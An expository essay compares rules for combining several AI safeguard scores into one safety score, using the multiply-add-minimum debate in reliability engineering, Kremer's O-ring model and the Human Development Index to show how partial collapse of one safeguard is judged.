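# Combining several safeguards into one safety score: multiplying, adding or taking the minimum

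## What is combined, and what partial collapse means

An overall safety score for an AI system often combines the scores of several safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent a harmful outcome. Evaluators test each safeguard separately, and a formula called the aggregation rule then turns the results into one number that a regulator or customer can read. The usual rules multiply the scores, add them or take the lowest. The choice of rule hardly matters while every safeguard is strong, but once one weakens, the same scores can make the system look well protected under one rule and nearly unprotected under another. Reliability engineers face the same problem with machines made of many parts, as do statisticians who rank countries by composite indices.

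### Three safeguards and their scores

A chatbot might have three safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the underlying language model to decline harmful requests. The second is an output filter, a separate program that inspects each answer before the user sees it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), an experimental comparison of defences for language models, puts two such filters, LlamaGuard and Self-Exam, in a separate category from defences that work on the incoming request. The third is human review, in which staff read answers that look suspicious and can hold them back.

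Layered safeguards are common. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems that put a filter on the input, a second model that classifies prompts or answers, and sometimes a probe that reads the language model's internal activations. Operators combine detectors because one may catch what another misses, though they rarely state this reasoning.

How the safeguards are arranged matters as well as how good each one is. In an all-needed arrangement, harm can occur if any one safeguard fails, as it would if the filter alone guarded against dangerous chemistry and human review alone against fraud. Engineers call this arrangement "in series", and NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of identical components in series, where the system fails as soon as any component fails. In an any-one-suffices arrangement, the safeguards are redundant,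 so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this "in parallel", and *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on reliability, describes such a system as still performing if at least one component works. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat two filters that see the same prompt this way. The relevant measure is then the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in the set fails to stop. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which arrangement the chatbot has.

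An axis is one separately scored dimension of safety, running here from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully effective). It usually measures the strength of one safeguard, but it can measure other things. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for AI agents (models that act through software tools), has separate axes for whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the danger and whether it finished the legitimate task.

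A score of 0.9 can be a probability or a grade. If refusal training stops 90 of 100 harmful requests, its score is a probability, and its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to stop, is 0.1. If an expert panel looks at a review team's staffing, training and hours and judges the team nine-tenths of the way to what it should be, the score is a grade, and no count of stopped requests would prove the panel wrong. One total can contain both kinds of score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rate language models on a public dashboard. They mark some benchmark answers by a fixed rule, which yields a frequency, and leave others to AI judges with a rubric, which yields something closer to a grade.

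Whether the scores are probabilities or grades affects how they can be combined. Suppose refusal training and the output filter each stop 90 of the same 100 requests. The number that both stop may be anything from 80 (they miss different requests) to 90 (they miss the same ten). An aggregation rule uses only the two scores, so it gives the same answer in all these cases. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, make the general point about statements that are true to a degree: if the degree of the whole is a fixed function of the degrees of its parts, those degrees cannot be probabilities, because probabilities do not combine that way. A fixed formula is legitimate for grades, but only the evaluator's purposes can make 0.81 the right total for two axes at 0.9, rather than 0.8 or 0.9.

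### The rules

The scores on the n axes are s₁, …, sₙ, and their weights w₁, …, wₙ are positive and add up to 1.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ |
| Weighted mean with a floor on each axis | the weighted mean if every score is at least f; otherwise the system fails |
| Bounded sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative |
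| Minimum | the lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ |

The geometric mean is the nth root of the product, so the two rank systems with the same number of axes in the same order, but on different scales. Ten safeguards at 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9 and a product of 0.35, which makes the product awkward for comparing systems with different numbers of safeguards. The geometric mean can also be weighted, using exponents. Emmerson and colleagues use it to combine a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. They let readers set w with a slider, and at w = 0 the result depends only on s.

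Weighted means are common in evaluations of AI agents. *AgentCanary* uses one and gives the largest weight to whether harm occurred. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes the plain average of three channels: tool use, resource access and information flow. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) lets an evaluator combine accuracy, explainability and robustness with an arithmetic, geometric or quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squared scores). All three means are power means, a family of averages with one adjustable exponent.

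A floor is a minimum score required on each axis, whatever the total. The phrase "additive with a floor" can refer either to the weighted mean with a floor on each axis or to the bounded sum, which behave very differently. The weighted mean with floors sets a pass mark for each safeguard and is lenient above it. The bounded sum has no floor on each axis, only a lower limit of zero on the total. It is 1 minus all the shortfalls, so three safeguards that each fall 0.1 short of perfection give 0.7. No other rule in the table gives a lower total for the same scores, unless failing a floor counts as a zero.

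The bounded sum comes from logic. *Fuzzy Logic*, the encyclopedia entry by Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera that also contains the notes on probability, gives three basic continuous ways to join two graded statements with "and": the minimum, the product, and x + y − 1 cut off at zero, which is the bounded sum for two axes. Every other continuous way is pieced together from these three. One condition on such an "and" is that joining a statement to a fully true one leaves the first statement's degree unchanged. The means break this condition. A safeguard at 0.5 and a perfect one average 0.75, so a developer could raise the score by adding an axis on which the system is flawless, without improving the weak safeguard.

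That is a case of compensation, where a high score on one axis makes up for a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for statisticians who rank countries, compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that has 6 on each. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean still permits compensation, but the lower the weak value, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop. This gives the uneven country more incentive to improve its weak indicators, since one more point on any of them raises its geometric mean by 19%, while one more point on any indicator raises the even country's by 4%. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022) likewise classify the arithmetic mean as compensatory, and the geometric mean and the minimum as partially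 compensatory or non-compensatory. With the minimum, high scores on other axes cannot make up for the lowest score.

Careful weighting does not stop high scores from compensating for low ones in a weighted mean. According to the OECD handbook, the weights in such a sum work as rates of exchange, not as measures of importance. With a weight of 0.5 on refusal training and 0.25 on human review, a two-point gain on review cancels a one-point loss on refusal training. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads financial documents, proves that this problem arises with any positive weights. If the critical axis has weight w, a system with 0 on that axis and 1 on all the others scores 1 − w. A system that scores slightly less than 1 − w on every axis ranks lower, although it has some protection on the critical axis and the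 other has none. For three equally weighted safeguards, that could mean 0.67 for the system without refusal training and 0.60 for a system at 0.6 throughout. The proof shows that such a pair of systems always exists, but not how often evaluators would meet one. The total should therefore be used to rank systems that have already met each requirement, not to decide whether they have.

With three axes, the bounded sum equals three times the plain average, less 2, as long as the result is above zero. In that range it ranks systems exactly as the plain average does, and a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another to the same extent. Its severity comes entirely from giving zero to every system whose average is two-thirds or lower.

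### One safeguard weakens

Suppose the chatbot's three safeguards each score 0.9, and users then find a way of phrasing requests that gets past its refusal training for half the requests it would previously have stopped. The refusal training score falls to 0.45, then to 0.09, and finally to 0. The filter and human review stay at 0.9 throughout. The weights are equal, and the floor, where there is one, is 0.5.

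| Refusal training | Product | Geometric mean | Mean | Mean with a floor of 0.5 | Bounded sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.365 | 0.71 | 0.75 | fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.42 | 0.63 | fails | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | fails | 0 | 0 |

In the top row the totals lie between 0.70 and 0.90, and with every safeguard at 0.99 they would lie between 0.97 and 0.99. In the third row they range from 0 to 0.63. The mean cannot fall below 0.60, however low refusal training scores, because the other two safeguards score 0.9. (The quadratic mean is more lenient still, at 0.74 in the third row.) The bounded sum is already 0 when refusal training scores 0.2, so it gives no credit for a safeguard that still stops one harmful request in five.

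The geometric mean falls slowly at first, then drops from 0.42 to 0 over the last 0.09 of the axis. Grading refusal training at 0.01 instead of 0 raises the total from 0 to 0.20, and I doubt that any panel can grade so finely.

 

The verdict in the second row depends entirely on where the evaluator set the floor. A score of 0.45 fails a floor of 0.5, but with a floor of 0.4 the same system would pass with a combined score of 0.75.

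In the table, the product and the minimum shrink together only because of the starting values. If human review had started at 0.5, refusal training could have fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the minimum, while the product would have fallen from 0.405 to 0.225.

The second and third rows show partial collapse, in which one safeguard loses much but not all of its strength while the others keep their scores. Total loss, in the last row, is easier to judge because every rule except the mean without a floor returns a zero or a fail. In a partial collapse, the rules give different estimates of how much protection remains. The retained fraction, which is the overall score after the weakening divided by the score before, makes these estimates easy to compare. When the score for refusal training halves, the product and the minimum retain 0.50, the geometric mean 0.79, the mean 0.83 and the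 bounded sum 0.36. When it falls to a tenth of its original value, the product and the minimum retain 0.10, the geometric mean 0.46, the mean 0.70 and the bounded sum 0.

Degradation is graceful if the loss of overall protection is no more than proportional to the loss in the weakened safeguard, on a stated scale. The choice of scale can change the verdict. If we compare the fractions retained, the bounded sum fails at the first step, where the safeguard loses half its strength and the total loses 64%. If we compare points, it passes, because both lose 0.45. The product passes on both scales, but only just on retained fractions, because it loses the same fraction as the safeguard. A large loss can therefore still count as graceful, such as a drop in the total from 0.729 to 0.073 when the weakened safeguard also lost nine-tenths of its strength.

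## The case for multiplying

When refusal training loses nine-tenths of its strength, the product of the scores also falls by nine-tenths. In some situations that is the right answer. Suppose each of the chatbot's three safeguards is the only defense against one kind of attack, every attacker tries all three kinds, and the failure of one safeguard doesn't change the chance that another fails. Out of 1,000 attackers, refusal training defeats 900. The filter also defeats nine-tenths of those, or 810, and human review defeats nine-tenths of the 810, or 729. The share of attackers who get nothing is therefore 0.729, the product of the three scores. With refusal training at 0.09, only about 73 attackers in 1,000 get nothing. In this case the product predicts a result that anyone could check by counting, and no other rule in the earlier table gives these numbers.

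Multiplying also prevents a developer from offsetting a zero with high scores elsewhere. The average ranks a system with two perfect safeguards and no refusal training above one that scores 0.6 on all three. The product reverses that order, with 0 against 0.216. The product does allow scores above zero to offset one another, but if one score halves, another must double, which a safeguard at 0.9 cannot do because scores stop at 1. The product's advantage over the average is small when every safeguard starts out strong. If all three start at 0.9, a fall in refusal training can be offset by perfecting the other two as long as it stops at 0.73 under the product or 0.70 under the average.

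### Layers of protection in the process industries

Chemical plants and refineries use multiplication routinely, in a method called layer of protection analysis. The standard guide is *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body in the United States. A team takes one accident scenario at a time, with one initiating event and one consequence: cooling fails, say, and a reactor overheats until it releases toxic gas. The team estimates how often the initiating event happens, perhaps once in ten years. It then lists the layers that could still prevent the release and gives each a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it. These are rough figures, usually powers of ten. An operator who responds to an alarm might get 0.1, an automatic shutdown 0.01 and a relief valve 0.01. The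 expected frequency of the release is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. If the company tolerates one such release in 100,000 years, the plant passes. If the relief valve then deteriorates until it fails one time in ten, the frequency rises tenfold and the plant is exactly at the limit.

Most of the judgement goes into deciding which layers to count. A layer counts only if it could prevent the consequence by itself, works independently of the initiating event and every other counted layer, and has a claimed failure probability that the company can verify by tests and records. An alarm that relies on the temperature sensor whose failure started the accident does not count. Two alarms that depend on the same operator to respond normally count as one layer. By the same standard, an output filter that uses the chatbot's own language model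 to check its answers would not count as a second layer in addition to that model's refusal training.

The method supports multiplication only under strict conditions, which must be met before any numbers are multiplied. It also multiplies the layers' chances of failure, because a release requires every layer to fail, whereas a product of safety scores multiplies the chances that each safeguard works.

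### The O-ring model

In economics the same formula describes work that one mistake can ruin. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other components worked. In the model, a product requires n tasks. Each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1, defined as the expected share of the product's full value that survives that worker's performance. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

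n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Ten workers of quality 0.99 preserve 90% of the possible value. If one of them drops to 0.5, the team preserves 46%, and half the value of the other nine workers' effort goes with it.

Under Kremer's definition of quality, a worker with q = 0.95 may either do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product otherwise, or always take 5% off its value. In his model, multiplying therefore works for grades as well as probabilities, provided that a grade means the share of the product's value that survives. The panel that judged a review team nine-tenths of the way to what it should be did not have such a specific meaning in mind.

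The gain from improving one worker equals the improvement times the product of the other workers' qualities, so the same improvement adds most in the best team. Kremer uses this to explain why skilled workers cluster in the same firms. Applied to safeguards, repairing refusal training from 0.45 to 0.9 adds 0.36 to the product if the other two safeguards score 0.9, but only 0.11 if they score 0.5. That is right if harm gets through whenever any safeguard fails, because two safeguards that each fail half the time would still let much of it through. Otherwise, multiplying misdirects effort towards systems that are already good. The O-ring model assumes that every task is needed, and its success in explaining wages and firms is not evidence that a chatbot's safeguards work that way.

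### Changing the units

Another argument for multiplying, which doesn't depend on probability, is that changing the units on an axis doesn't change the ranking. Averaging the raw numbers can change it. Suppose an evaluator measures how many hours a team of testers needs to break refusal training and what percentage of harmful answers human review catches. System A scores 2 hours and 90%, and system B scores 4 hours and 60%. The averages are 46 for A and 32 for B, so A is ahead. If the time is measured in minutes instead, the averages are 105 for A and 150 for B, so B is ahead.

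With the geometric mean this cannot happen. If the evaluator multiplies the first axis by any positive constant c, the totals for two systems with scores a and b become

(c·a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n) = c^(1/n) × (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

(c·b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)^(1/n) = c^(1/n) × (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)^(1/n)

Both totals change by the same factor, so B ranks above A in both hours and minutes. Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch, in *Meaningful Environmental Indices* (2004), proved a stronger result for indices that combine quantities such as emissions of different pollutants. If each quantity has a true zero and its own freely chosen unit, then under mild conditions a geometric mean, weighted or not, is the only kind of index whose ranking does not depend on the units.

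Scores from 0 to 1 still have a unit, because somebody chose what counts as 1. If 20 hours of resistance earns full marks and the evaluator later demands 40, every score on that axis halves. Multiplying keeps the ranking of systems the same after such a change, unless the evaluator caps scores at 1, because systems above the old limit then change by different factors. The ranking can also change if the evaluator moves the zero or replaces success rates with miss rates.

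### The Human Development Index

The longest public argument about multiplying concerns the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used to compare countries since 1990. The index combines health, education and income. UNDP converts each to a score between 0 and 1 by setting a lower bound for 0 and an upper bound for 1. In 2010 the bounds for life expectancy were 20 and 83.2 years, so a life expectancy of 47 years scored 27/63.2, or 0.43. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic mean of the three scores to the geometric mean.

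The main reason for the change was to control how far one dimension could compensate for another. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), writing for UNDP's report office in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain that under the old formula, a dimension's priority did not depend on how badly a country was doing in it. They wanted to allow some substitution, since money can partly make up for a disability, but also to limit it, since schooling means little to someone who is starving. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez gives the example of a country that ought to put more weight on health after an HIV epidemic than it did before, although the old formula kept that weight the same.

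UNDP's staff also used the argument from units. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) reported that Japan ranked six places above France with the arithmetic mean, but that raising the upper bound for life expectancy by ten years reduced its lead to four. With the geometric mean, Japan stayed three places ahead whatever the upper bounds. When UNDP switched to the geometric mean, it also stopped capping values above the upper bounds, as the argument requires. Changing the lower bounds could still alter the ranking, which Klugman and colleagues thought reasonable because those bounds represented the minimum a society needed to survive.

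The trouble came from a lower bound. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, estimated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and $8,800 in Qatar. Zimbabwe's index would therefore have risen if life expectancy had fallen by a year and income per person had grown by 52 cents.

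The figure follows from the slope of the formula. Let H be the index, L life expectancy and Y annual income per head, with lower bounds of 20 years and $163. One more year of life raises H by H / [3(L − 20)]. One more dollar raises it by H / [3Y × ln(Y/163)]. Dividing the first by the second gives the implied value of a year:

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 and an income of $176, just above the lower bound of $163. The logarithm of 176/163 is therefore only 0.077, and the formula gives 176 × 0.077 / 27, or $0.50, which matches Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, traces the bound to Zimbabwe's income in 2008, so the supposed subsistence level was also the actual income of a poor country in a very bad year.

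The same calculation separates the effect of multiplying from that of the bound. The table uses 2010 figures for both countries (Qatar's income was about $79,400 and its life expectancy was 76). The last row changes only the income floor.

| Formula and income floor | Value of a year, Zimbabwe | Value of a year, Qatar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, $163 | $18 | $8,200 | 450 |
| Geometric mean, $163 | $0.50 | $8,800 | 17,500 |
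| Geometric mean, $100 | $3.70 | $9,500 | 2,600 |

Even the arithmetic mean gives a ratio of 450, because taking the logarithm of income makes a year of life worth about a tenth of income in every country. The geometric mean makes the ratio nearly 40 times larger. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, likewise found that the change of bounds alone did not cause the fall in poor countries' valuations, and that the change of formula lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The last row suggests that the two causes worked together, since a floor $63 lower would have removed most of the increase in the ratio.

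When scores are multiplied, a country with one score near zero gains little by improving the others. Zimbabwe had the lowest Human Development Index in the world, 0.14, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 0.24. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index*, Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe could have closed that gap with an income of $240, whereas it would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to do so through health alone, or 41 years of schooling through education alone.

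### The replies

Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office, answered that the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to lead a decent life, and that nobody should read its slopes as the value of longevity. Income adds almost nothing to capabilities in rich countries, so matching a year of life there takes a great deal of income. That explains the 450 in the table but not the rest. Ravallion replied that UNDP could not dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant when it had changed the formula because the old trade-offs were wrong. He seems right on this point, since how far one axis may make up for another is a question about trade-offs, whatever the index measures.

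Rodríguez had a better point about the size of the practical effect. Sub-Saharan Africa's average index was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Zambrano (2011), in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, a background study for UNDP, also found that the two formulas ranked countries mostly the same way. Where they differed, he judged the new ranking closer to what the index was meant to capture. A formula can have extreme slopes at the bottom of one scale and still produce a fairly ordinary ranking, because few countries score that low.

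Anand's objection is ethical. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life adds less to the index in a poor country than in a rich one with the same life expectancy, and he thinks a year should count equally everywhere, as it did under the arithmetic mean. This is another case of Kremer's property that an improvement is worth more when the other components are high. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends it. Anyone offered an extra year would rather spend it with enough to eat and some education, so the year adds more to a life that has them. Whether to help the poor country first is a separate decision, and the world can give it priority because it is worse off. Similarly, a low marginal gain in a safety score is not by itself a reason to neglect a weak system.

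Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, proposed an alternative based on work by Satya Chakravarty rather than a return to the arithmetic mean. It takes a concave function of each score, such as the square root, and averages the results. Each axis then shows diminishing returns, but the gain from one axis no longer depends on the levels of the others, so a zero on income would no longer cancel a gain in health.

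Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, compared the Human Development Index with the alternative and found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs but less sensible rankings. He suggested asking the public what the trade-offs ought to be and building an index from the answers. Evaluators of AI systems need good trade-offs when they use a score to decide where the next month's work should go, and a good ranking when they use it to compare finished products. Zambrano had to judge trade-offs and rankings against ideas of human development, but evaluators of safeguards can sometimes do better by comparing a ranking with how often harm got through.

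UNDP kept the geometric mean but changed the lower bound on income. A floor of $100 already appears in a worked example for Viet Nam that BYJU'S (2018) reposted from a UNDP technical note, apparently the 2011 edition. According to *Augmented Human Development*, in 2014 UNDP set the income bounds at $100 and $75,000 and the upper bound for life expectancy at 85. UNDP still uses the $100 floor in its *HDR25 Technical Notes*, on the grounds that official income figures for the poorest economies miss subsistence farming and other unpaid production.

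Lowering the zero point for income from $163 to $100 made a large difference at the bottom. With the income bounds from the Viet Nam example and its other 2010 scores unchanged, Zimbabwe's index would have nearly doubled, from 0.14 to about 0.26. Viet Nam, with an income of $2,805, gained only about 3%, since its index is 0.593 with the $100 floor and would be 0.577 with a floor of $163.

### Scores close to zero

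A safeguard that has partly collapsed is in the same position as Zimbabwe. Anyone who multiplies scores has to decide what zero means, and Fleurbaey advises setting it where things are so bad that performance on the other axes no longer matters. By that standard, no formal schooling is a poor zero, since almost everyone learns something from their family. "Refusal training stops none of the test requests" may also be a poor zero, because testers tend to collect requests that get through, and a model that fails on all of them may still refuse most ordinary misuse. If there is no strong argument for one particular zero, Fleurbaey recommends checking whether the conclusions hold with a different one.

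The geometric mean is steep near zero because of the root, not the multiplication. Grading refusal training at 0.01 instead of 0 raised the chatbot's geometric mean by 0.20, but raises the product by only 0.008. The product rises linearly with each axis score, and its slope is the product of the other scores, here 0.81. The slope of the geometric mean is the mean divided by three times the axis score, which grows without limit as that score approaches zero. Fleurbaey thinks critics exaggerate the problem, and calculates that with the other two axes at 0.5, the slope stays below 3 until the weak axis falls below 0.02. Few countries score that low, but a badly broken safeguard easily could.

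Both rules give the same trade-offs, though they differ in steepness. If refusal training scores 0.01 and human review scores 0.9, one point of refusal training is worth 90 points of human review. If the true score for refusal training is 0.02, one point is worth 45. An evaluator who cannot distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 therefore cannot tell whether a point of refusal training is worth 90 points of review or 45.

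Replacing zeros with small positive numbers makes matters worse, because the result then depends on which number is chosen. Anand reports that for another multiplicative index, on gender inequality, UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%, and he asks why it chose that figure over 0.01%. In the chatbot's case, using 0.001 instead of 0.01 would cut the geometric mean from 0.20 to 0.09. Anand also notes that with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at zero. Whether that is a defect depends on the system. If the zero means that harm gets through every time, the improvement has prevented nothing, and the total should stay at zero.

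### The number of axes

A raw product falls whenever an evaluator adds a safeguard that scores below 1. If the chatbot gets a fourth safeguard that scores 0.95, the product drops from 0.729 to 0.693. When the new safeguard is a second check on answers that the others already cover, the score falls even though users are safer. But if it guards against a kind of attack on which the chatbot had never been tested, the lower score is correct, because the earlier one left out a way to fail and was too high.

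The geometric mean only partly solves this. It rises from 0.90 to 0.91 when the fourth safeguard scores 0.95, but it would fall to 0.87 if that safeguard scored 0.8, even though a redundant check that catches four-fifths of harmful answers does not endanger anyone. Taking the root also makes each collapse look smaller as the number of safeguards grows. When one of three safeguards fell to a tenth of its score, the geometric mean retained 0.46 of its value. With ten safeguards it would retain 0.79, while the product retains 0.10 in both cases. The raw product is therefore better for comparing a system with itself before and after a failure, where the difficulty of comparing systems with different numbers of safeguards does not matter.

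Even that comparison depends on how finely the evaluator divides the axes. Suppose the evaluator scores refusal training separately for English and for other languages, and one new trick halves both scores. The product falls to a quarter of its value, whereas with a single axis it would have fallen to half for the same chatbot. In Kremer's formula, output also grows with the number of tasks, which counteracts this effect, but a safety score doesn't grow with the number of axes. An evaluator who multiplies therefore needs a rule for what counts as one axis, much as process engineers need one for what counts as a layer.

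### When one failure changes the next

The opening calculation assumed that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail. Suppose instead that human reviewers read only conversations in which the filter has blocked something. The filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful answers, each in a separate conversation, and the reviewers catch 90% of the harmful answers they read. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 10 of the 1,000 answers getting past both safeguards. The actual number is 100, because the reviewers never see the answers the filter missed.

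Multiplication is still the right operation, because the chance that two things both happen is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Here that is 0.1 × 1. The error was to use the reviewers' miss rate on answers in general instead of their miss rate on answers that the filter missed. The same correction applies to chances of holding. Two safeguards that each hold in 90 cases out of 100 may both hold in 80 to 90 of them, but multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 always gives 81. Testing each safeguard separately can't show where in that range a system lies, so an evaluator has to run the filter on the requests that refusal training let through.

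## The case for adding, with a floor on each axis

When failures are rare, adding the safeguards' chances of failure gives nearly the same answer as multiplying their chances of success. Suppose a chatbot can cause harm by three separate routes, each with its own safeguard, and the safeguards fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. Adding gives a 6% chance of at least one failure. If the failures are independent, the exact chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 5.9%. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two safeguards fail together, which are rare when each failure is rare. The approximation gets worse as safeguards weaken. Three failure chances of 10% add up to 30%, while the exact chance is 27.1%. Three of 40% add up to 120%, which is impossible, while the exact chance is 78.4%.

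The sum of the safeguards' failure probabilities is never less than the chance that at least one fails, even when safeguards fail together. The bounded sum (one minus that total, or zero if the total exceeds one) is therefore a lower limit on the chance that they all hold. As long as the bounded sum is above zero, the plain average ranks systems in the same order.

If each harmful request meets only one safeguard, the mean of the safeguards' scores, weighted by the share of harmful requests each one meets, is exactly the fraction stopped. This is true even if the safeguards are weak, and whether or not their failures are independent. The earlier argument for the product depended on every attacker trying every kind of attack. Suppose instead that half of all harmful requests meet only refusal training, 30% only the filter and 20% only human review. If the three score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, together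 they stop 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12, or 81% of harmful requests. But the shares can change when attackers learn which safeguard is weak. If refusal training collapses and most attackers switch to requests that meet only refusal training, a mean that uses last month's shares will overstate the protection.

Averaging also reduces measurement noise. If three scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of their mean is 0.029, whatever the scores are. The geometric mean is just as steady when all three safeguards score 0.9. But when the refusal training score has fallen to 0.09, an error of 0.05 on that axis alone moves the geometric mean up by 0.07 or down by 0.10. However, averaging shrinks real changes as much as errors. The fall in the refusal training score from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers the mean by only 0.27.

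Errors cancel in an average only if they differ from axis to axis. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a chatbot test in which the filter LlamaGuard judged the answers in all seven categories of harm. Human annotators checked 660 answers that it had flagged as unsafe and found 302 of them safe. A judge that flags too many answers in every category also biases the average.

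Anyone can read the trade-offs in a weighted mean from its weights. *AgentCanary* gives a weight of 0.6 to preventing harm, 0.2 to recognising the danger and 0.2 to finishing the job when an agent has a legitimate job to do and an attack is hidden in its emails, memory or tools. A critic who thinks that finishing the job should earn no safety credit can dispute that last weight. With these weights, a drop of 0.1 in the harm-prevention score lowers the total as much as a drop of 0.3 in the recognition score, whatever the agent's current scores. Under a geometric mean, that trade-off would change with the scores, as the value of a year of life did between Zimbabwe and Qatar. When the user's own request is the attack, there is no legitimate job to finish, and the weights become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When there is no attacker and the agent misjudges an ambiguous request, the whole weight goes to preventing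 harm.

### When preferences add

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), worked out when an additive score represents what a decision-maker wants. When outcomes are uncertain, the condition is that the decision-maker cares about how likely each result is on each axis but not about which results occur together.

A choice between two coin tosses tests this. In the first, heads means the output filter and human review both work perfectly, and tails means both fail completely. In the second, heads means only the filter works, and tails means only human review works. In either toss, each safeguard has a one-in-two chance of working, so the two tosses must have the same rating under any additive score.

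Whether an evaluator should agree depends on what happens when a safeguard fails. If the filter alone guards against dangerous chemistry and human review alone guards against fraud, both tosses leave one kind of harm unguarded on average, and an evaluator who counts harms has no reason to prefer either. If both safeguards protect one secret and either failure is enough to reveal it, the first toss is better, because it keeps the secret half the time and the second never does. If either safeguard is enough to prevent the harm, the second toss is better, because one of them always works. Adding is therefore right for separate harms that accumulate, but it scores the second toss too high when one failure is enough to cause the harm, and too low when one working safeguard is enough to prevent it.

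Without uncertainty, a weaker condition is enough. With three or more axes, the trade-off between any two must not depend on the levels of the others. But this condition only guarantees that the evaluator can add the scores after rescaling each axis. The geometric mean also meets it, because it gives the same ranking as the sum of the logarithms of the scores. To justify averaging the raw scores, an evaluator must also argue that raising a safeguard from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

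### How a missing safeguard can pass

The main objection to adding is that high scores on some safeguards can hide the complete failure of another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calls this compensatory masking and proves that no choice of positive weights prevents it. With three equal weights, for example, scores of (1, 1, 0) average 0.67, while scores of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) average only 0.6.

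The problem grows with the number of axes. With ten equal weights, a system that lacks one safeguard entirely but scores 1 on the other nine gets a total of 0.90, which beats a system that scores 0.89 on all ten. Giving an axis more weight helps, but only some axes can have a heavy weight. For a system that scores (1, 1, 0) to lose to one that scores 0.6 on all three axes, the missing safeguard needs a weight above 0.4, and three axes cannot all have that because the weights sum to 1. *AgentCanary* gives harm a weight of 0.6, so an agent that lets the full harm happen can score at most 0.4 in total.

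The proof doesn't rule out cases where the ranking is right. If each harmful request meets only one safeguard and the traffic divides equally among the safeguards, the system with scores of (1, 1, 0) stops more harmful requests.

An evaluator who wants to keep such systems out might demand a high total. Suppose one axis with weight w scores x and all the others are perfect. The total is 1 − w(1 − x), which is the highest total that any system with x on that axis can reach. A pass mark t therefore rejects every such system only if

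t > 1 − w(1 − x).

With three equal weights, a chatbot without refusal training can still pass if the pass mark is two-thirds or lower. The pass mark must exceed 0.767 to reject a chatbot that scores 0.3 on refusal training and perfectly on the other two safeguards. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

| Equally weighted axes | To reject an axis at 0 | To reject an axis at 0.3 | To reject an axis at 0.5 |
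|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Marks this high also reject systems that aren't especially weak on any axis. With ten axes, a mark just above 0.95 rejects every system with an axis at 0.5, but also one that scores 0.94 on every axis. The bounded sum has the same limitation, because it gives zero to every system whose average is at or below the figure in the second column.

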